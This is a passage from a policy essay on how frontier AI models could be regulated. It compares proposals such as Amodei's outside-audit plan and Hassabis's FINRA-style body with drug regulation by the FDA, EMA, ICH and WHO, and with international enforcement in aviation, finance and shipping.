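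An AI agency funded by fees in the same way would find it harder to stay independent. The FDA collects fees from hundreds of companies and can lose any one of them without much trouble. An AI regulator funded equally by six developers would lose a sixth of its budget if one stopped paying. The fees would therefore have to be compulsory, and the regulator should not have to bargain with the developers over its deadlines.

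### A federal review without a licence

The White House considered a stricter approach. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the economic adviser whose remark provoked the beta blocker essay, said that AI should be proven safe "just like an FDA drug". But in the executive order he signed on 2 June, President Trump created a voluntary 30-day review and disclaimed any intention to license models.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to the resulting framework at the White House in early August. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, including its thresholds and the list of models it covers. Some secrecy makes sense, since a published test of weapons knowledge could help people who want to build weapons. But if the criteria are secret too, outsiders can't check whether officials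 treat rival companies alike, and capture would be very hard to detect.

The government also has powers outside the voluntary review. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring approval before every release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the United States already has something like the FDA's veto, but without a published procedure or the written reasons and hearing that a drug company can expect.

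The June restriction also shows the risk other countries would take by relying on an American agency. It applied to foreign users, so the department was protecting American interests, which may differ from those of the people who lost access.

Finding people with the right expertise is also difficult. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Chris Fall had resigned as director of the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Excluding former employees of AI companies reduces one risk of capture but also rules out many of the people who know most about frontier models.

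In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called for FDA-style approval of AI. A law could give an agency the veto that the June order left out, but the agency would still need testers that the companies have not already hired.

### Outside audits with government power to block

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes compulsory testing by outsiders, which would apply to his own company. He had previously backed laws that only required transparency, because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, and an early law might have produced paperwork while missing the real risks. He now considers the dangers clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed about AI and cybersecurity.

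Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his model, as *Certified Safe* did. Qualified outsiders would test models above a computing threshold for four risks:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

The government could block or reverse a release, but only over these four risks. The short list makes it harder for politicians to punish a company for something else, such as the opinions its chatbot expresses. Amodei also wants explicit protection against political favouritism. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

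Anthropic (2026) published a framework that covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These conditions exempt universities and start-ups, but they also exempt a developer that catches up on a small budget, even if its model is dangerous. DeepSeek's V3 would have fallen below the computing threshold, according to the company's published figures.

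Under the framework, each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator would read the unredacted version, examine the developer's most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

Anthropic is less definite about how to block a model and offers governments a range of options. In one, an agency could act if it found any of four violations:

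- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
- the developer's or the evaluator's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then fine the developer, block it from releasing more models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court first, or bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

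That last safeguard would give the evaluator much of the agency's power. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model gives little help with making a pathogen, and the agency's scientists disagree. The agency could question the evaluator's qualifications or access, but it could not act solely because it thought the conclusion was wrong. A company that wanted a lenient result would then have more reason to try to influence the evaluator than to try to influence the agency.

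This option is also closer to the 1938 drug law than to the 1962 one. A developer could release a model unless the agency stepped in, and the framework does not expressly require a new outside evaluation before each release. It is still stricter than OpenAI's proposal of eight days earlier, whose evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

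### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. The earlier example of 100 products, 80 of them safe, shows the damage this could do. Passing a single test was enough to clear the 0.90 approval threshold, even though 20% of the unsafe products also passed.

Now suppose a developer can go to three evaluators whose mistakes are independent and show the regulator only the best result. An unsafe model fails all three tests with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so about 49% of unsafe models get at least one pass. Almost every safe model does too. Of the 100 models, about 80 safe and 10 unsafe ones now have a pass. The probability that such a model is safe is about 0.89, just below the threshold, so the regulator should refuse it even if every evaluator is honest. The regulator could prevent this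 selective reporting by requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission, or by choosing the evaluator itself.

The framework suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common industry fund could pay them. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this approach. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly selected group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.

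Under the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment achieved alone. An AI regulator would also find it harder to check its auditors, because no instrument measures a model's danger as reliably as a probe in a chimney measures smoke.

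### An AI version of FINRA

A new body would carry out the 30-day check that Hassabis proposed in July 2026. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally must belong to FINRA, which can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

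Under Hassabis's plan, the industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need to pay for top researchers and a great deal of computing. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier models, and would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security tests. Its rules could apply to open and closed models from any country. Unlike ISO or the FDA, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading AI laboratories.

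Once the voluntary tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis sets no date for this and does not say who would decide whether the tests had worked. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a clear, precise plan for making the rules mandatory, according to Kahn.

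A mandatory version could not be purely private. In November 2024 a US appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably bars a private body from putting a company out of business without that review. A private AI body might likewise need a federal agency to confirm its refusals before they took effect.

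The idea won support quickly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that the treasury secretary had helped develop a similar plan for a body under the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it. The industry's support could mean that the design is practical or that companies expect it to be lenient.

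FINRA's record gives some support to the second explanation. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label risky firms "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, though SLCG has a commercial interest because it advises law firms in securities disputes. Anthropic's framework would address Bennett's complaint by scaling fines with a company's worldwide revenue.

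Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to companies paying the agencies that rate their debt, which damaged public trust in ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's rules require its board to have more public members than industry members, but the public members can also develop conflicts of interest.

FINRA is also of little use as a model for security. Its examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas an AI body could discover that a model can hack into power stations. With early access to every leading laboratory's models, the body would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If intelligence agencies took it over for that reason, it would be less accountable to the public.

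Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work among institutions. Funders outside the industry would pay for the rules that define a safe model, and companies would pay for shared testing tools. Organisations with a record of serving the public, such as the research institute RAND, would run the tests. Companies would also sign multi-year agreements tying their payments to access, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

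The multi-year agreements seem the most useful of these changes, because they would stop a company from punishing a critical tester at the next release. The ban on industry money for rule-writing is harder to apply. Governments or foundations would have to fund the work, and most of the experts writing the rules would still come from the industry or hope to work there.

### Auditors that the companies choose

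President Trump signed a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

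By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The auditors may therefore start a month before the minimum standards exist, and each company will set its own. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, by contrast, works from a published text that the company did not write alone, under rules for certifiers that ISO also publishes. The accord has no random assignment or common fund to protect the auditors' independence. An auditor who finds a serious danger can tell the company but cannot stop the release.

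Earlier voluntary commitments on AI, which sixteen companies made to the White House beginning in 2023, had mixed results. Judged on public information up to the end of 2024, OpenAI met 83% of the criteria for keeping them and Apple met 13%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but the public had no way to know. The accord could still be useful if the auditors publish their findings, because customers, investors and legislators could act on them.

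### Attempts to make reviews compulsory

Congress has not required any of this. In September 2026 a group of senators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By 29 September, the day of the accord, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to advance his own AI safety bill, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 1 October 2026).

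By early December members of Congress had three newer proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues find large differences between them. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most like FDA approval, because it would require every advanced model to be approved before release. Independent organisations would do the testing under both that bill and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

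The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

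Evaluators who work inside a company see much more than visitors do, but they may come to share the views of the staff they work with every day. The agency could rotate evaluators between companies and have others repeat part of their work.

### What an international body could take over

The plans divide regulation into jobs, and some of those would be much easier than others to hand to an international body.

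| Job | Closest model | Could an international body do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write test methods and rules for evaluators | ISO | Yes |
| Recognise competent evaluators | The accreditation bodies that work with ISO's standards | Yes |
| Assign evaluators and pay them | Neither ISO nor the FDA | Yes, if developers cannot refuse |
| Review evidence about a particular model | The FDA | Yes, but it would need states' help with secret material |
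| Permit or forbid a release | The FDA | Only if states give it that power and carry out its decisions |

The accord and the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan are closer to ISO than to the FDA, because a company can decline to take part and keep selling. The compulsory stage of his plan and the MONITOR Act resemble the FDA. Amodei's plan combines the two models by using qualified private evaluators, as in certification, and letting the government act on their findings.

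Neither Amodei nor Hassabis proposes giving an international body a veto. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to agree on compatible safety rules and share chips, with each country keeping full authority over its own affairs. Hassabis hopes an American body would be a starting point for shared international standards. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allies such as Japan, South Korea and Britain would readily accept standards from a body that American companies pay for, and they would reserve seats for allied governments from the start.

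Assigning and paying evaluators may be the most valuable job to move to an international body. The body could choose evaluators from several countries, so that no developer faced only evaluators from its own country or only from a rival's. Member states could collect a compulsory levy from developers and pass it on to the body, which would prevent a company from withholding payment from an evaluator it disliked. A government could still withhold the money to protect its own companies. The WHO has a similar problem because most of its budget comes from voluntary contributions, many of which donors reserve for particular purposes.

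Classified test results would be the hardest to share. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the laboratory and classified details of dangerous capabilities. An international body could publish the ratings, but the United States and China would probably not let each other's officials read the classified details about their own models. Governments would then have to accept a rating without seeing the evidence, or send inspectors whom both sides trusted to read it.

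## How drug approval works across borders

No organisation can approve a drug for the whole world, and the World Health Organization cannot permit or forbid a drug's sale in any country. The European Union comes closest, with a single approval that covers all its member states. Elsewhere, governments share parts of the work, such as test rules, application forms and factory inspections, but each makes its own final decision on approval.

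### One approval for the whole EU

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has evaluated drugs for the EU since 1995. Its centralised procedure is compulsory for biotechnology products, drugs for rare diseases and new treatments for conditions such as cancer, AIDS and diabetes, according to the European Commission. A company submits one application, and approval lets it sell the drug throughout the EU.

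| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific evaluation and opinion | EMA's committee on human medicines | 210 days, longer if questions remain |
| Sending the opinion to the Commission | EMA | 15 days |
| Draft decision | European Commission | 15 days |
| Comments on the draft | Member states | 22 days, or 15 for points of language |
| Final decision | European Commission | Within 67 days of the opinion |

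The whole procedure takes about nine months, plus any time the company needs to answer questions. The EU will shorten the evaluation by 30 days, to 180, and cut EMA's committees on human medicines from five to two, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* (2026). The Commission proposed the reform in April 2023 and Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026, but EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that most provisions will apply only from December 2028, more than five years after the proposal.

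The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has few scientists of its own to evaluate drugs. Each member state nominates a member of EMA's drug committee, and two of those members, usually from different countries, lead the evaluation of each drug with staff from their national agencies. The committee can decide by majority, but the European Commission issues the binding decision because EU case law limits how much discretion the EU can give an agency. National inspectors and courts do most enforcement.

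This works because the member states have agreed to be bound by EU law, and because a company that objects can go to the EU's courts. In 2020 the Commission refused to approve Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. Its maker, D & A Pharma, complained that the experts EMA had consulted were not impartial. In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the EU annulled the refusal on grounds of procedural fairness, without finding that the drug worked. The Commission then sent the committee's opinion back to EMA, as the agency's *Hopveus* page records.

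The European Commission's decisions on drug approvals have no direct force in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are outside the EU, but under a 1999 agreement the three governments issue corresponding decisions of their own, according to guidance from HALMED, Croatia's medicines agency. States that refuse to be bound directly by an AI regulator could likewise agree to issue decisions that match the regulator's. But these three countries are small economies that already follow most of the EU's single-market rules, and the United States and China have no such tie to each other.

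The EMA's procedure would be easier to copy than its legal force. An international AI body could ask two national institutes, neither from the developer's home country, to evaluate a model together, then submit their findings to a committee of all its members. This body would need far fewer staff than one that did its own testing. Making the result binding would take a treaty, and probably a court that governments and companies accepted.

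### When regulators disagree about the same drug

The Hopveus judgment also delayed EMA's review of lecanemab (sold as Leqembi), an antibody for early Alzheimer's disease. EMA had just consulted its neurology experts on the drug, but after the ruling it annulled their advice because of possible conflicts of interest, according to Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations*. In July 2024 EMA's committee recommended refusing the drug, a year after the FDA had fully approved it.

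Both regulators reviewed the same main trial, in which 1,795 people took lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months. Patients on the drug declined by 0.45 points less on an 18-point scale than those on the placebo, a difference of about 27%. The drug also caused brain swelling or bleeding in some patients, which was occasionally fatal. People with two copies of a gene variant called ApoE4 were at much higher risk. The FDA approved the drug with a prominent warning. The EMA's committee at first thought the benefit too small to justify the risk, but in November 2024 it recommended approval only for people with one copy of the variant or none. The Commission approved the drug on those terms in April 2025.

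Two regulators can reach opposite decisions on the same drug without either making a scientific error. Under the decision rule, a regulator should approve a drug if its probability of being safe exceeds H/(B + H), where H and B are the weights the regulator gives to the possible harm and the benefit. Suppose both regulators put the probability at 0.85 and B at 10. If one puts H at 40, its threshold is 0.80 and it should approve, but if the other puts H at 90, its threshold is 0.90 and it should refuse. More data might bring differing probability estimates together, but it would not settle how bad the harm is compared with the benefit.

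A single world approval would need a voting rule to settle such disagreements, and the choice of rule would matter a great deal. If ten regulators had to agree, and each had an independent 90% chance of approving a good product, only about 35% of good products would be approved. If one approval were enough, and each regulator had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad product, about 65% of bad products would be approved. Real regulators see much of the same evidence, so their mistakes overlap and the true figures would be less extreme. A majority vote avoids both problems, but it forces some countries to accept a product they consider dangerous or do without one they want.

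Governments can tolerate disagreement about medicines because the harm from a drug falls mostly on patients in countries that allow it. Europe's initial refusal protected European patients regardless of what the FDA had done. A country could similarly protect its job applicants by refusing to approve an AI hiring system, but refusing an open-weight model that helped people make a pathogen would not protect its population if another country allowed the model's release. The case for a common decision is therefore much stronger for a few dangerous capabilities than for AI in general, and an international regulator could leave the rest to national governments.

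### A common application form

Regulators found it much easier to agree on paperwork. In 1990, drug regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Companies had been repeating tests and rewriting applications because each market had different requirements. Like ISO, ICH is now an association under Swiss law, but its members include regulators, who can put its guidelines into effect themselves.

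An ICH guideline goes through five steps. Experts from regulators and industry first agree on a technical text. The members then endorse it as a draft, each regulator consults the public in its own region, and the regulators adopt the final version. Finally, each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own law. The FDA usually publishes it as guidance that is not legally binding, though a company that departs from it should expect to explain why.

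One of the guidelines concerns how long companies must test a drug on animals such as dogs before it goes on sale. The United States had generally wanted 12 months and Europe had accepted six. In 1998 they settled on nine, but the regulators kept room to differ. Under the text, Europe would still accept six months, and the FDA said some drugs might still need 12.

ICH's most useful product is probably the Common Technical Document, which its members agreed on in 2000. It divides an application into five parts. The first contains forms and labels specific to each region. The second summarizes the evidence, and the other three cover the drug's chemistry and manufacture, the laboratory and animal studies, and the human trials. A company can send largely the same version of these last four parts to every regulator.

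A common format saves companies money and makes applications easier to read, and regulators give up no power by accepting it. A common decision would require a government to answer to its own citizens for a judgement that foreigners had made, and it would have to suit countries with different diseases, treatments and attitudes to risk. This explains why FDA and EMA reviewers can read nearly the same lecanemab file and reach different conclusions.

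AI developers could use a similar dossier. Four common parts might cover the model and its training, tests of dangerous capabilities, tests of safeguards, and security and past incidents. A national part would cover local languages and laws. The EU's code of practice already calls for a safety report from developers of the most advanced models before release, and other governments could accept the same report with their own additions. The details of dangerous capabilities would need a separate restricted part because, unlike a drug company's trade secrets, they could help an attacker.

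ICH is also a warning about letting industry help write the rules. Industry associations were founding members, and critics have long complained that they shaped testing requirements to reduce companies' costs. China's drug regulator joined in 2017, after the main guidelines had been in use for years, which shows that rival countries can join once the work is useful to them.

### Approval backed by buyers

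The WHO has no legal power over drug makers, but it influences them through its prequalification programme. The programme began with vaccines in 1987 and added medicines in 2001, at first mainly for HIV. WHO assessors, many of whom work for national regulators, review the manufacturer's data, and inspectors check the factory. The WHO publishes a list of the products that pass.

Each country still has to authorise a product on the prequalification list before it is legal there. The list matters because UN agencies and international funds use it to decide what to buy. UNICEF supplies vaccines for nearly half the world's young children, so a vaccine maker that fails prequalification loses a very large customer.

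The WHO can also suspend UN purchases of a product. In April 2022, after an inspection found manufacturing problems at the Indian company Bharat Biotech, the WHO suspended UN supplies of the company's Covid vaccine, Covaxin, which was on a separate list for emergencies. The company agreed to correct the problems. India continued to use the vaccine, which the WHO had no power to prevent.

A group of governments could set up a similar list for AI and agree to buy only models that had passed a common evaluation. They would need no new power to ban models, and the evaluators could remove a model from the list quickly. However, no AI buyer has anything like UNICEF's share of the vaccine market. Leading developers sell mostly to companies and individuals, who could ignore the list. A list would probably do more to improve the AI that hospitals and ministries use than to prevent a dangerous release.

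### Relying on another regulator

Small regulators cannot repeat every FDA or EMA review. Many use reliance instead, where they draw on another regulator's findings but remain responsible for the decision. Recognition goes further, because the regulator accepts the other's result as its own.

Since January 2024, even Britain's large medicines agency has been able to rely on approvals from the United States, the EU, Japan and several other places. It aims to decide within 60 or 110 days, depending on the product, and can still refuse approval. Under Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, regulators in several countries review the same cancer drug at about the same time and discuss their findings, but each makes its own decision.

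Governments accept each other's inspection findings more readily than each other's approval decisions. Under an agreement that took effect in 2017, the United States and the EU accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but neither has agreed to accept the other's drug approvals. The FDA first assessed every EU country's inspectors, which took until 2019. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the FDA has continued to use reports from trusted foreign regulators in place of some of its own inspections.

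AI institutes could start in the same way. After checking the British team's methods, Japan might accept its test of whether a model can write working cyberattacks, and still decide for itself what risk to allow. The developer would face fewer duplicate tests, and the 30-day review that American companies accepted in 2026 would not have to be repeated in one country after another.

When countries rely on another country's regulator, its mistakes can spread to them. Other countries had largely relied on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and European officials insisted on their own review before it could fly again. A country that relies on a foreign evaluation therefore needs enough expertise to notice when something is wrong, and the legal right to withdraw its acceptance.

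### The African Medicines Agency

African countries with very different resources are trying to build a shared regulator. The African Union adopted the treaty for an African Medicines Agency (AMA) in February 2019, and it came into force in November 2021. The agency started work in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2025. Nigeria became the 34th state to ratify the treaty, according to Obinna's *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state* (2026). The African Union has 55 members, and allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026) urged the remaining 21 to join.

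In *Africa's New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel* (Adepoju, 2026), AMA director general Delese Mimi Darko says the agency will centrally review vaccines, complex products and others that matter for public health. It will leave ordinary drugs such as paracetamol to national regulators. Normally, only states that have ratified the treaty can benefit from the central reviews. South Africa, which has one of the continent's stronger regulators, had not ratified it when Darko spoke in July 2026. Darko blamed long parliamentary procedures for many of the delays in ratification, but also said that some national agencies had feared the AMA would replace them.

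Individual countries remain responsible for their own decisions under the African Medicines Agency, according to allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (2026). In October the agency set up seven technical committees of experts to advise on matters such as clinical trials, inspections and the safety of medicines after sale. Shared reviews seem to save time. The median joint assessment in the East African Community fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023, though a manufacturer still has to get approval in each country afterwards.

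The programme that preceded the agency also tested a continent-wide review between November 2023 and October 2025. Of 21 products, it listed 12 and rejected two, and companies withdrew the other seven, according to EMA's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*. The listings are meant to help national regulators decide and do not authorise sales. EMA and the Gates Foundation paid for the pilot. The African agency has published no detailed account of how it will fund itself long term.

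The agency began work six years and eight months after the treaty was adopted. At the same pace, an AI treaty adopted in December 2026 would produce a working body in August 2033. The delay is a good reason to begin with agreements that institutes can make without parliamentary approval, even if a treaty has to follow. It also suggests that an AI body should promise national regulators a role from the start, since they can otherwise advise their governments not to join.

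### The FDA outside the United States

The FDA can regulate foreign companies without a treaty because they want to sell to Americans. In 2022, 58% of the companies making drugs for the US market were overseas, according to CIDRAP, a health policy centre at the University of Minnesota. An American inspector has no right to enter a factory in India or China, but US law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker delays or refuses an inspection, and the FDA can then stop the drug at the border.

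The FDA's inspections have been weaker abroad than at home. Domestic visits are almost always unannounced, whereas the FDA has generally given foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The pandemic left a backlog of factories that inspectors had not visited in five years or had never visited. By 2025 the FDA was making about 3,000 foreign inspections a year across all its products, compared with about 12,000 in the United States. That May it said it would make more unannounced visits abroad, building on a pilot in India and China. These visits require inspectors, and the GAO found that inspectors had generally been leaving faster than the agency could hire them.

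A country with a large market can also depend so heavily on a supplier that it cannot punish that supplier. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found shredded and torn quality records at an Indian factory owned by Intas, which made about half of America's supply of cisplatin, a common cancer drug. Intas halted production, and hospitals across the United States ran short. In 2023 the FDA allowed imports of cisplatin from a Chinese manufacturer that it had not approved for the American market.

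An AI regulator in a large market could copy the rule on inspections by barring foreign developers from selling a model unless evaluators had full access to it, and by treating a refusal of access as a failed test. A developer might stay out of the market instead. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a Llama model that could process images, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. A ban would also harm users more if no domestic model were as good, much as the loss of one factory harmed American cancer patients.

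Governments with large markets hold this kind of power. Smaller countries have little say in how it is used, as the American restriction on two Anthropic models showed in June 2026.

### Joint testing by national AI institutes

Governments have begun to share AI testing in a way that resembles ICH's early work. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026), the governments' network was founded in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

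The institutes have run three joint exercises. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, which tested one of Meta's open-weight Llama models in November 2024. According to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The teams gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. Both the models' safeguards and the reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers varied by language. A model that passes a test in English may therefore need another in Swahili or Telugu, which is a good reason to involve institutes whose staff speak those languages.

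The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists the subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants mainly wanted to work out how to run such tests, and did not set out to rank the models or declare any of them safe.

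UK AISI lists nine of the network's ten members as participants in the third exercise. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is the one not listed. The American institute did host the other members in San Diego that December, when they changed the network's mandate. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that they also renamed the network from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

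The San Diego meeting produced a preliminary consensus on how to run automated evaluations. According to NIST (2026), the consensus reflects many of the American institute's efforts, and the institute will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The members have since published a shared document on best practice. They share an interest in reliable measurement, as drug regulators did in 1990, but none has agreed to accept another member's result in place of its own.

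An unreleased model that one institute considers too dangerous would be a harder test. The British and American institutes came closest to that situation in late 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, but the companies had volunteered and neither institute could have blocked the releases. The network lacks even this much access to Chinese models. The American institute evaluated several DeepSeek models in September 2025, after the company had released them for anyone to download.

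## How an international body could make states comply

The AI institutes can share test results without enforcement power, but a regulator would need it. Copying the FDA would not provide that power, because the FDA relies on a national government's courts and customs officers, and an intergovernmental body would have neither. Its inspectors could enter a data centre only with the local government's permission, and only that government could shut the data centre down.

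A treaty also binds only the states that accept it, and most treaties let them leave after giving notice. In January 2025 the United States, then the WHO's largest funder, announced that it would leave the organisation, and it left a year later. The EU binds its members more tightly than most organisations do, as its single approval for drugs shows, but its members can still leave, as Britain did.

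*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) argues that international bodies can compel cooperation only if they control a bottleneck, meaning something that others need and cannot easily get elsewhere. For example, the International Monetary Fund has money to lend, and ICANN, the nonprofit that manages internet domain names, can make a web address stop working. Bodies with no bottleneck of their own can use their members' airports, banks and harbours.

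### Airlines, banks and ships

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each government supervises its airlines and airports. It publishes the results but cannot ground an aircraft. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, explain that countries with large aviation markets enforce the standards. If the FAA, the US aviation agency, decides that a country's regulator falls short of ICAO standards, it can restrict that country's airlines. China and the EU have related rules.

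In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*, 2021). The Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries fell from 32% before the downgrade to about 27% in the first half of 2023, according to Argus' *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023). The head of Mexico's airline chamber, who had an interest in the matter, put the loss at more than a billion dollars (Skift, 2023).

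Mexico regained its rating after 28 months. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) describes how American experts helped the Mexican regulator fix the problems. The pandemic disrupted air travel in these years, so the downgrade may not explain all of the lost market share. Because the FAA made its own assessment, the case is evidence more for the power of a large market than for the effect of ICAO's audits.

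The effect on safety is harder to measure. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* cites an ICAO report that found a correlation between countries' audit results and their accident rates, but this may be because rich countries have both better regulators and newer aircraft. Compliance is also incomplete. ICAO put the average country's implementation at about 68% at the end of 2024, when six countries had nine unresolved "significant safety concerns" between them.

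The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, has even less formal authority. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 without a treaty, and its 40 recommendations are not legally binding. But it publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls and a "black list" of the worst cases. Banks elsewhere then check payments to and from those countries more closely, or refuse them.

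In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Pakistan spent more than four years on the list and completed a 34-point programme before FATF removed it in October 2022. Trager and colleagues cite figures that put worldwide compliance with the recommendations at 76% of countries in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They add that money laundering is hard to measure, so it's unclear how much of it the new laws have prevented.

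Each country is responsible for the ships that fly its flag, and owners can register their ships in countries with lenient authorities. AI could share this problem. To address it in shipping, the conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) let countries inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain dangerous ones. Inspectors must not treat ships from countries outside a convention more favourably than those from member countries, so a government cannot exempt its ships from inspection by refusing to join.

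Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff (2008) studied Swedish inspection records and found that ships had 63% fewer deficiencies at their next inspection. Some of that drop could be chance, because a ship inspected in unusually bad condition will often look better next time anyway. Port inspections also miss ships that can avoid strict ports. Since 2022, for example, hundreds of old tankers with doubtful insurance have carried Russian oil to buyers who make fewer checks.

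### Nuclear inspections

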